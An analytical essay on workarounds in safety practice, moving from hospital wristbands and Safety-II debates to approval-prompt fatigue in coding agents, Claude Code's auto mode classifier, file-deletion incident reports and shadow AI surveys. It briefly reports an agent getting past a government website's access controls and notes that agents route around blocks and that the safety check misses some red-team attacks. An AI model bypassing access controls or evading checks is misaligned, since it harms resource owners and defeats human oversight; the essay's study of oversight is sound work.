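The copied wristband is worse on most counts, mainly because it produces a false match. But a small change could make each workaround safer or more dangerous. If the nurse reliably confirms the patient's identity before scanning the copy, this restores much of the lost protection. The computer's warnings are useless if nobody is standing at the door.

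Hospitals could turn such judgments into policy by sorting rules by colour, as *I know I shouldn't but …* proposes. Staff could work around a green rule if doing so helps the patient and they deal with any new risk. They could work around an orange rule only with a senior colleague's guidance, and could never work around a red rule. Confirming a patient's identity before giving insulin would be an obvious candidate for red. The hospital would then have to make sure nurses could follow that rule at 9 p.m. on a ward with seven patients per nurse, perhaps by keeping a wristband printer nearby.

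## Does learning from ordinary work make organisations safer?

Hospitals spend a lot of staff time studying ordinary work, hoping to reduce harm to patients, but very few researchers have checked whether it does. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) screened 5,298 records and included 22 articles, all from hospitals in high-income countries. The articles described 16 tools for learning from success or everyday practice, and nobody had tested five of them. The review leaves out FRAM and two older methods, which other reviews had already covered.

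Learning from Excellence is the tool researchers have studied most. Staff report something a colleague did well, the colleague receives the report, and a team looks through the reports for lessons. Other tools include debriefings after a case, short team meetings and interviews.

Most researchers measured whether a tool gave insight into the work or whether staff liked it. At a French children's hospital, 93% of staff who answered a survey were satisfied with the team running the scheme, but none of the changes in the survey results was statistically significant. At a Swedish newborn unit, staff spent five to ten minutes in the afternoon discussing how they had succeeded that day. Most measures of safety culture didn't change, and staff found it hard to learn from problems they had already solved, because they took the solutions for granted.

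Only a few studies used objective measures. Two of them reported results that matter directly to patients: fewer cardiac arrests and lower antibiotic use. Birkeli and colleagues rated both as high quality, but neither had a control group.

### Fewer cardiac arrests in a Scottish hospital

McGregor (2017) describes a project in a Scottish acute medical unit. Cardiac arrests fell from 4.3 to 1.1 for every 1,000 patients who were discharged or died. (The review misprints the first figure as 4.3 per 100.)

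The review lists this project as "Save of the Month". The team chose a patient whose care went very well, put the anonymised story up in the staff room and discussed it. Later they asked why the care had worked and how to make that happen more reliably. But the unit made many other changes during the same project. Staff began checking vital signs at fixed times, used a checklist for patients with low oxygen, and discussed the sickest patients first at the daily briefing. Some of the other changes came out of Save of the Month, but McGregor collected no data on it, so nobody can tell how much it contributed.

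The "baseline" period, October 2014 to February 2016, also includes more than a year of the project, which began in July 2014. The unit joined the project because its arrest rate was among the highest in the organisation, and wards chosen for a high rate often improve later by chance.

Cardiac arrests were falling elsewhere in Scotland too. ihub's *Reducing cardiac arrests for people at risk of deterioration in hospital care* reports an average of 17 fewer people a month having an arrest, based on 16 hospitals between 2013 and 2019. The wider trend probably doesn't fully explain the unit's improvement, because the unit's share of its hospital's arrests fell from 26% to 11%. If patient numbers stayed steady, arrests fell by about three quarters in the unit and by about one quarter in the rest of the hospital. Something in the unit probably helped, but it could have been the checklist.

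Earlier research on cardiac arrests shows why a control group matters. Many hospitals have emergency teams that staff can call when a patient gets worse. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* (Buist, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) notes that several individual hospitals had fewer arrests after introducing such a team. But a randomised trial in 23 Australian hospitals, which Gooneratne and Walker summarise, showed no benefit.

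### Lower antibiotic use after praise

The antibiotic study, *Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship in a Pediatric Intensive Care*, took place in a children's intensive care unit in Birmingham, England. Jones, Isaac and colleagues sent staff 554 reports over six months praising good antibiotic practice, and followed up with 76 short interviews. Compared with the same months a year earlier, antibiotic doses per patient per day fell by 6.5%, and doses of meropenem, which acts against a wide range of bacteria, fell by 17.6%. Infections that patients caught in hospital didn't change significantly.

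Comparing the same months accounts for seasonal differences, but not for anything else that changed between 2016 and 2017. The National Health Service required hospitals to reduce antibiotic use every year, so some decline might have happened anyway. The unit had used Learning from Excellence since 2014, so the study tested extra, targeted praise on staff who were already used to praise.

The intermediate results were mixed. The share of prescriptions that were legible and stated both a reason and a review date rose from 46% to 73%. Written evidence of a daily review rose from 36% to 66%, which could have led doctors to stop some antibiotics sooner. But staff didn't get better at recording when they had decided to treat, although the project tried to improve this too. Jones and colleagues accept that their intervention may not explain the whole improvement, and suggest a trial in other settings.

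Even if the praise worked, it's weak evidence for Safety-II, because the project team decided in advance what a good prescription looked like and praised people for writing one. That is a friendlier way of getting staff to follow the standard, and it doesn't require anyone to find out how staff actually do the work.

### What watching the work revealed

The Scottish project is better evidence that studying ordinary work uncovers hidden practices. Patients differ in how much oxygen their blood should contain, so doctors and nurses write down a target for each one. McGregor's team found that they wrote it in any of four places, depending on personal habit. The support workers who measured oxygen levels looked at only one of the four, the observation chart. If the target was written elsewhere, a dangerously low reading could pass as normal. The team asked everyone to use the observation chart,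 and recognition of low oxygen rose from 60% to 90%.

Staff also explained why the first timetable for checking vital signs didn't work. The team changed the timetable three times in response to what it learned.

| Arrangement | Complete checks | Problem that remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. | 60% | The 8 a.m. check clashed with washing, meals and medicines |
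| Checks at 6 a.m., 10 a.m., 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. | 70% | Staff had to remember which patients needed more frequent checks |
| A board outside each room with the time of the next check | 90% | A patient could move before the check was due |
| Patients' initials added, with colours for urgency | 95% | |

These percentages are rough because they come from samples of about five patients a week, but the discovery about the four places doesn't depend on them. One careful observer can establish that a practice exists, whereas showing that a programme reduces harm requires a fair comparison between places or periods with and without it. This is the main reason the evidence that studying ordinary work reveals hidden practices is so much stronger than the evidence that it reduces harm. In the barcode study by Koppel and colleagues, observers also found many workarounds that the computer logs missed.

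Some hidden practices protect patients. Verhagen and colleagues mention an experienced secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients taking blood thinners before surgery. This wasn't formally part of the job, but if a treatment plan looked unusual, the secretary could phone to check whether the doctor had intended it. A hospital that reorganised its secretaries without knowing about the checklist could accidentally remove a safety check.

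Ordinary accident investigations can miss what happens in everyday work. Birkeli and colleagues describe a review of investigation reports at a large London health trust that identified 144 mismatches, such as staff shortages. Just under half had led to no proposed action, and one of the reports' main weaknesses was that they didn't describe how people actually did the work.

### Is Safety-I a straw man?

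Leveson objects that nobody really practises Safety-I as it is described, and the US Navy is a good example. Until 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every two or three years in peacetime. After the loss of the *Thresher*, it set up a programme called SUBSAFE to prevent submarines from flooding and being unable to recover. Leveson wrote in 2020 that no submarine in the programme had been lost in 57 years. Rather than waiting for accidents to investigate, SUBSAFE's staff spend most of their effort on audits, training, documentation and managing risk.

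The label fits hospitals rather better. Leveson herself says that health care has focused heavily on investigating harm after it happens, often with unsophisticated methods, although hospitals also work to prevent it. Verhagen and colleagues, citing a commentary by Rebecca Lawton, add that some older safety models already included the wider system around an accident, but that people neglected this part in practice.

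So Leveson is right that much of Safety-II isn't new. That matters for the history of the field and for how much credit Hollnagel deserves, but a hospital that has never watched its nurses give medicines could still learn from doing so.

### Can success teach anyone about safety?

Leveson also argues that people learn little from success and sometimes learn the wrong lesson, as in the normalization of deviance. Clinics used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose.

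She also objects to the phrase "things that go right" because it can mean almost anything. A chemical plant may meet its daily production target while polluting the surrounding area. Managers who count output as success would record more things going right even as the pollution poisoned more people.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a good outcome as proof of a safe practice, but less so for someone who studies ordinary work to find out what people do. A researcher who sees nurses scanning copied wristbands can report that the hospital has lost its identity check, even if every patient so far has received the right drug. Leveson similarly recommends that organisations check whether the assumptions behind a design still hold once people are using it.

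Verhagen and colleagues suggest using accidents to help choose what to study. If several investigations concern intravenous drips, for example, the hospital can study how staff normally set them up and ask what was ordinary about the cases that ended badly. This makes the task manageable, since no hospital can study everything that goes well.

### Should safety depend on people adapting?

Leveson disagrees with Safety-II most deeply about design. According to Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020), she thinks engineers haven't done their job if safety depends on people adapting. Resilience engineers reply that this dependence is inevitable because complex systems are messy.

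Leveson gives the example of hospital tubes that carry oxygen, medication or food. If all the tubes have the same connector, a nurse can attach the wrong one. The hospital can tell staff to be careful, which reduces mistakes, or it can buy a different connector for each type of tube so that the wrong one doesn't fit. The second option costs more, but it doesn't depend on a tired nurse noticing the mistake.

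She doesn't want to remove human judgment, though. In her view, engineers keep people in systems because people can handle the unexpected, but they can only do so if the design gives them timely information and a way to intervene. During the Fukushima nuclear accident, the operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but their adaptability could not make up for the placement of electrical equipment they needed in the basement, where the tsunami flooded it.

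The two sides therefore agree more than their language suggests, since both accept that people will adapt and both could use a study of everyday work. They differ mainly on what to do with the results. Leveson's criticism would be fair if a Safety-II programme praised nurses for catching wrong connections but kept buying the same tubes.

### Where is the evidence?

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) criticises Safety-II and related movements from the perspective of occupational safety, which tries to prevent injuries to workers. He argues that their ideas are untested, that they borrow older methods to solve actual safety problems, and that no peer-reviewed research shows whether any of their propositions are valid.

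His own evidence comes from Australian construction companies, which since 1994 have used "positive performance indicators" to measure what they do to manage safety. Researchers have rarely found a reliable link between these indicators and safety outcomes. That's a good reason not to assume that a rising count of positive things means fewer injuries. But the indicators track management activity, so we can learn little from them about the value of watching how people work.

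Cooper's other example, deep-sea fishing, is weaker. Captains who make all the decisions keep working in increasingly dangerous conditions, and he cites research in which formal safety structures halved the rate of fatal incidents. He presents this as a contrast between resilience engineering and traditional safety. But a captain who decides alone to keep fishing in a storm is under commercial pressure with nobody to check him, and Safety-II programmes don't recommend that arrangement.

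Cooper's central point still holds. The Scottish and Birmingham projects had already been published when he wrote, but neither can isolate the effect of learning from success. Two years later, Verhagen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Safety-II, also found few studies that had developed and tested an intervention.

The first of their two partial replies is that Safety-II can explain why some traditional projects worked. A large project in Michigan reduced bloodstream infections from catheters with a checklist, a supply cart and other measures. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that it may have worked partly because each team had to adapt the checklist to its own routine. This is plausible, but explaining a success afterwards is only weak evidence for a theory.

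The other reply is that counting adverse events may be the wrong way to judge a programme that aims to build abilities such as learning and responding. One proposed alternative comes from education, where teachers judge competence partly from portfolios of work. A portfolio might show that a ward has become better at discussing its problems. But a hospital that claims patients are safer as a result will eventually have to show that fewer of them come to harm.

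### From describing work to changing it

Verhagen and colleagues mainly criticise Safety-II researchers for describing work in detail but offering little guidance on how to improve it. The Scottish project suggests one way to do this. After studying what people did, the team introduced a standard chart, a timetable and a checklist. These are traditional Safety-I measures, but they suited the work better because the team had watched it and asked the staff about it.

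Organisations that combine the approaches also have to choose where to allow variation. Verhagen and colleagues recommend strict routines for repetitive, predictable work, such as a highly specialised clinic performing the same operation many times. For patients with several illnesses and many doctors, they warn that extra barriers can add complexity and make care less safe, so staff need clear goals and more freedom in how to reach them. This advice is sensible, but a lot of work falls between these two cases, and a manager would still have to decide how to classify each process.

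### Which objections apply to AI?

Leveson's argument for better design is stronger for AI than for hospitals, because fixes to AI products are easier to distribute. A hospital that discovers copied wristbands may have to buy printers and retrain staff ward by ward. An AI developer that learns why people approve an agent's commands without reading them can change the permission prompt for every user in one update, so it has little excuse for leaving users to cope with the existing design.

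But central updates can remove something users had come to depend on, and a mistake reaches everyone at once, so the company has good reason to learn how people use the product before changing it. The company also can't fix everything. If programmers approve commands unread because their manager has set an impossible deadline, it is up to the deployer to fix the problem.

Safety-II treats people as a resource because nearly everyone in a hospital or cockpit is trying to do the job well. This reasoning is weaker for a public AI assistant, because some users want to cause harm and removing an obstacle for them would be a mistake. The company running the assistant also can't interview most of its users, so it may struggle to tell a frustrated nurse from someone planning a poisoning when both reword a question the assistant has refused.

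The agent may also adapt. When the OpenAI agent described earlier got past a government website's access controls to collect hospital data, it completed more of its task. Someone who judged success by finished tasks would have recorded one, like the manager of Leveson's chemical plant. So a company shouldn't give its agents the trust that Safety-II extends to nurses and pilots.

Cooper's demand for evidence is easier to meet in software. A company could randomly give half its users a redesigned prompt and compare the results, which is very hard to do with hospital wards. How many sessions it would need depends on how common the harm is. Suppose the harm occurs in a share p₁ of sessions with the old design and p₂ with the new one. When both shares are small, the number of sessions needed in each group is roughly

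n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall from one harmful session in 1,000 to one in 2,000, a company would need about 47,000 sessions in each group. For a fall from one in a million to one in two million, it would need about 47 million. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if the sessions are independent. A large company could run the first trial fairly easily, but even the second would be too small to detect a change in the rate of a catastrophe that might happen once in ten years.

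For rare catastrophes, Leveson's approach is the better starting point. The company could use STPA to identify the controls it relies on, then study ordinary use to see whether those controls work. For example, if it relies on a person to read every command that deletes data, it can check whether people do, without waiting for an agent to delete something important.

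## How do programmers work around approval prompts in coding agents?

The AI developer Anthropic has run this kind of check on its own coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which the agent asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and a programmer was supposed to read each request and decide. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in real use and found that 15 also ask people to approve actions while the agent is working.

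Approval prompts depend on the programmer having time to read them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Some of these actions, such as reading a file in the project, need no approval, but Wang and colleagues note that a single task can still produce dozens of prompts.

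Programmers can click "yes" without reading the prompt, tell the agent to stop asking about a certain kind of command, or turn on bypass mode, which removes the prompts altogether. The last two are settings, so Anthropic can count how many people use them.

### How often do people approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave these figures for Claude Code. The shell is the program through which an agent runs text commands on a computer.

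| What Anthropic counted | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users approved | 61% |
| Active command-line users who had written their own rule to exempt shell commands from approval | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

Claude Code offers all of these settings, so using them doesn't break the product's rules. A narrow exemption, such as letting the agent run one project's tests, is arguably part of the design. But many exemptions are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% exempt a whole programming language such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they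 are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one; otherwise, about 24% of active users had a broad rule. The share of users with a rule was also growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that programmers approve commands without reading the prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of commands, which is more than people actually approve. So we'd expect a high approval rate from careful readers as well as from people who click without looking.

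Users turn down 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task. Turning down a plan is often a way of asking for changes, so it isn't the same as refusing a command, but it shows that users do push back when they have an opinion. The analysis of 400,000 sessions found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Permission prompts concern how to do the task, which users mostly leave to the agent.

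### Can people spot a dangerous command?

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out how well people read the prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

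The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the check allowed.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
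| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The person adds so little partly because people did worse than usual on the 116 commands that the check missed. They refused 13.6% of all the commands, and at that rate they would have refused about 16 of the 116, but they refused 6. Radpour warns about this kind of correlated error.

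People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. The check's performance didn't change. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who had answered 50 prompts by that point may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

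The 13.6% is also an average. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment can't show whether everyone would catch about one in seven or a careful minority would catch nearly all of them and the rest none. The difference matters to a programmer who reads every prompt and is wondering whether to keep doing so.

### Replacing most of the prompts

Anthropic responded by adding a setting to Claude Code called auto mode, in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions. Safe actions go ahead. When the check blocks a risky one, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to ordinary prompts. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, although users who had chosen a different default could keep it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*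 (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except under a special configuration for US health-privacy law.

In auto mode, Claude Code also ignores broad exemptions that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the check. These rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. This is roughly like a hospital introducing wristbands that scan properly and removing the copied barcodes from the carts on the same day. Removing only the exemptions would have sent programmers back to the prompts they were trying to avoid.

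Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the change. It says auto mode lets its models work longer without interruption, and that teams using it produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permissions entirely. The check has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May.

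Anthropic also compared the harm that occurred with and without auto mode. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, including only accounts that had agreed to share data. The model scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

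### How good is this evidence?

The harm comparison is the weakest part because it uses only flagged sessions. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each contain serious harm. The safety system flags all the harmful sessions plus some harmless ones, for a total of 381 in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode. The share of flagged sessions with serious harm would then be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, as Anthropic found, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Without knowing how many sessions took place in each mode and how the system chose which to flag, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the flagging.

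Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and anyone who follows this advice will do their most dangerous work with manual approval. That would make manual approval look worse, however well people read what they approve. But auto mode may attract people who give the agent more ambitious tasks, which would make auto mode look worse.

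The experiment is stronger because people and the check judged the same commands, and 800 against 6 is far too lopsided to be chance. But Anthropic designed the study, built the check and sells the product. The testers also had nothing to lose. A programmer working on her own code might recognise the name of a folder she needs to keep, or might be in more of a hurry than a paid tester, and the experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

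It also contained only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often the check wrongly blocks harmless ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action, and that it was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful review of high-stakes systems.

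Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also spent two weeks attacking the check with synthetic examples. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate on these deliberately difficult attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents where they can't reach anything harmful, which is close to Leveson's argument for tubes that don't fit the wrong connector.

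### Do people always miss so much?

Two independent experiments suggest that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent handling emails, documents and purchases. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. For example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file containing the full invoices.

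Each volunteer saw one of four prompt designs. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth design combined the facts from the log into one statement of what the action would do, and volunteers approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information, and the difference between the last two designs could easily be due to chance.

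Better decisions took longer, with the median rising from 16 seconds under the conventional prompt to 33 seconds under the combined statement. At that rate, 60 prompts would take 33 minutes, and a programmer with 40 minutes to finish her work would be tempted to write a broad exemption however good the prompts were. The volunteers also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests with the fuller designs, 86% to 88% compared with 92%.

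*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes the other experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, a second had an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

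Standing rules blocked the least overreach. Approving each action blocked about 20 percentage points more, and the automated reviewer blocked about 14.5 points more. The rules weren't especially lax, since people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule. Yan's participants were reluctant to allow actions in advance, whereas many Claude Code users do so with very broad rules, so the two groups may need different fixes.

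People who approved each action did at least as well as the automated reviewer in Yan's study, but far worse in Anthropic's. The share of dangerous requests may explain much of the difference. Half of the requests in the first experiment were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 in the second, so participants were often reminded to look closely. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones, which is much closer to normal programming work. Neither of the smaller experiments lasted long enough for people to answer 50 prompts.

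### What do programmers say they do?

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or to outside services.

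Programmers who reviewed code carefully weren't much more careful with approval prompts. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference could be due to chance. Reviewing code can't make up for an unread prompt, because some actions leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of the programmers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

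Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among programmers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They can't tell whether the awareness or the approval habits came first, and other differences between the groups may explain the result. Even so, it gives companies little reason to expect that a training video about past incidents would solve the problem. The security interviews by Kirlappos and colleagues support the same conclusion, since nearly all those employees already cared about protecting information.

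The survey relies on self-reports, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions, many because they were completed suspiciously fast. The researchers also note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. This justification is weaker for the 65 respondents whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed. These respondents reported approving without close review more often than other programmers did for six of the seven types of action.

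For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (people could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people may not notice themselves becoming less careful.

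Some interviewees thought reading everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring because the agent kept asking for similar ones. A third said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and read nothing. None of them wanted the agent to do anything dangerous. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

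Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than preference. If a programmer clicks "yes" 200 times in an afternoon because she is tired, an agent that learns from past decisions could permanently treat such actions as acceptable to her.

### Workarounds in damage reports

Incident reports can also reveal a workaround after it goes wrong. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. The researchers used an AI agent to help classify the causes and reviewed its labels.

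In 80 of the reports, auto-approval was one of the causes. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports record what the user was trying to do. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. An investigator could learn from this that the protection made ordinary cleanup too difficult.

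These reports can't show how risky auto-approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but that similarity doesn't establish that auto-approval adds almost no risk. The reports cover 13 products over two years, a quarter of the reports concern weaknesses that hadn't yet harmed anyone, and people may be reluctant to admit that they turned off the prompts.

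Zhong and colleagues used what they learned to build a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It prompts the user in advance only about access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes at the end. The user still has to decide whether to accept the changes, but can see what happened to the files instead of having to predict it from a line of code.

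### Lost oversight or sensible adaptation?

A programmer who turns on auto-approval gives up her chance to stop an action before it happens. She loses little oversight if she would have caught only one dangerous command in seven, and perhaps one in 20 by the end of the afternoon. She may do more good by reading the plan, watching the agent and testing the result.

The best evidence for this second view comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy,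 from approving each action to intervening when something needs attention.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because interruptions nearly doubled but experienced users still let more than nine in ten turns run without interrupting.

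Longer turns could cancel out even that increase. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, the agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, new users who interrupt 5% of turns make one interruption per 100 actions, while experienced users who interrupt 9% make 0.75. This calculation is rough because one study counted how many sessions people had completed and the other rated how well they knew the task. But it shows that users may interrupt more turns without supervising the agent more closely.

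According to Anthropic, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons it lists is specifically about danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of programmers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A programmer who is watching can catch an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong problem, but is much less likely to catch a deletion that takes less than a second. Agents also find ways around obstacles, so stopping one action may not prevent the same result.

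Wu and colleagues found that programmers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. This suggests that auto-approval is not mostly a sensible adaptation, because programmers who were adapting sensibly would protect themselves in other ways. There is some evidence on the other side, since 82% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more willing to grant permission when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment.

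Some programmers turn off approval prompts sensibly, but nobody has shown that most do. A programmer who turns them off while working on a disposable copy of a project, with a backup and no passwords the agent can reach, loses very little protection. If she does the same on a computer connected to the company's customer database, she may be removing the last check before an action she can't reverse. Both cases appear in Anthropic's figures as sessions that started in bypass mode.

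## How does everyday use of AI assistants depart from the plan?

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work that the employer hasn't approved or doesn't know about. An office worker who pastes a customer list into a free chatbot may leave no trace that her employer can see, whereas programmers who turn off approval prompts leave one in the product's settings. Most of what researchers know about shadow AI comes from asking people.

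### What do office workers do with AI?

An employer who allows AI usually expects people to use the tools it has chosen, keep confidential information out of other tools, and check the output. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey that covered all three. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the University of Melbourne researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including 32,352 employees. The samples roughly matched each country's adult population by age, gender and region. The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study.

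Of the employees who used AI, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer (people could choose both). The survey also asked how often people had done each of a list of things at work, with answers from "never" to "very often". The headline figures count everyone who didn't answer "never", including people who answered "rarely".

| What employees reported | At least rarely | Sometimes or more often |
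| --- | --- | --- |
| Uploaded company information to a public AI tool | 48% | 34% |
| Used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines | 44% | 31% |
| Used AI without knowing whether it was allowed | 56% | 38% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 42% |
| Made mistakes in their work because of AI | 56% | 31% |

So about a third of AI users uploaded company information at least sometimes, rather than nearly half. This share is only an indirect measure of shadow AI, because some employers approve public tools and "company information" could mean anything from customers' details to already published sales figures. The share could also be too low, since people may admit to less than they do, even in an anonymous survey.

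Among employees whose organisation banned generative AI, 67% had uploaded sensitive or copyrighted material, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective. They may be right, but these figures aren't enough to establish it. A company may ban AI because its staff keep uploading such material, and companies whose staff use AI heavily have more reason to write a policy. Employees with a policy may also be better at recognising what counts as sensitive.

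Employees in health care and social assistance were among the least likely to use AI at work and the least trusting of it. But once the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, they found no difference between industries in complacent or inappropriate use. This is weak evidence about hospital wards, because the researchers didn't sample each industry representatively, and "health care and social assistance" includes many people who never treat a patient.

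An incident count would reveal very little of this. Uploading a file does no visible harm, and if the information later leaked, the company would have to trace the leak to one employee's chatbot session. Mistakes are easier to notice, but a manager who found one might never connect it to AI, because 57% of employees had presented AI output as their own or avoided revealing that they used AI.

### Why do people go outside the approved tools?

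Convenience is probably a large part of why people depart from the plan, since anyone can open a free chatbot and start typing without approval or training. Pressure may matter too. Almost half of the employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, and those under more strain at work reported more complacent use, although the correlation was modest (0.31). Some people don't know the rules. Only about two in five said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know whether it had one.

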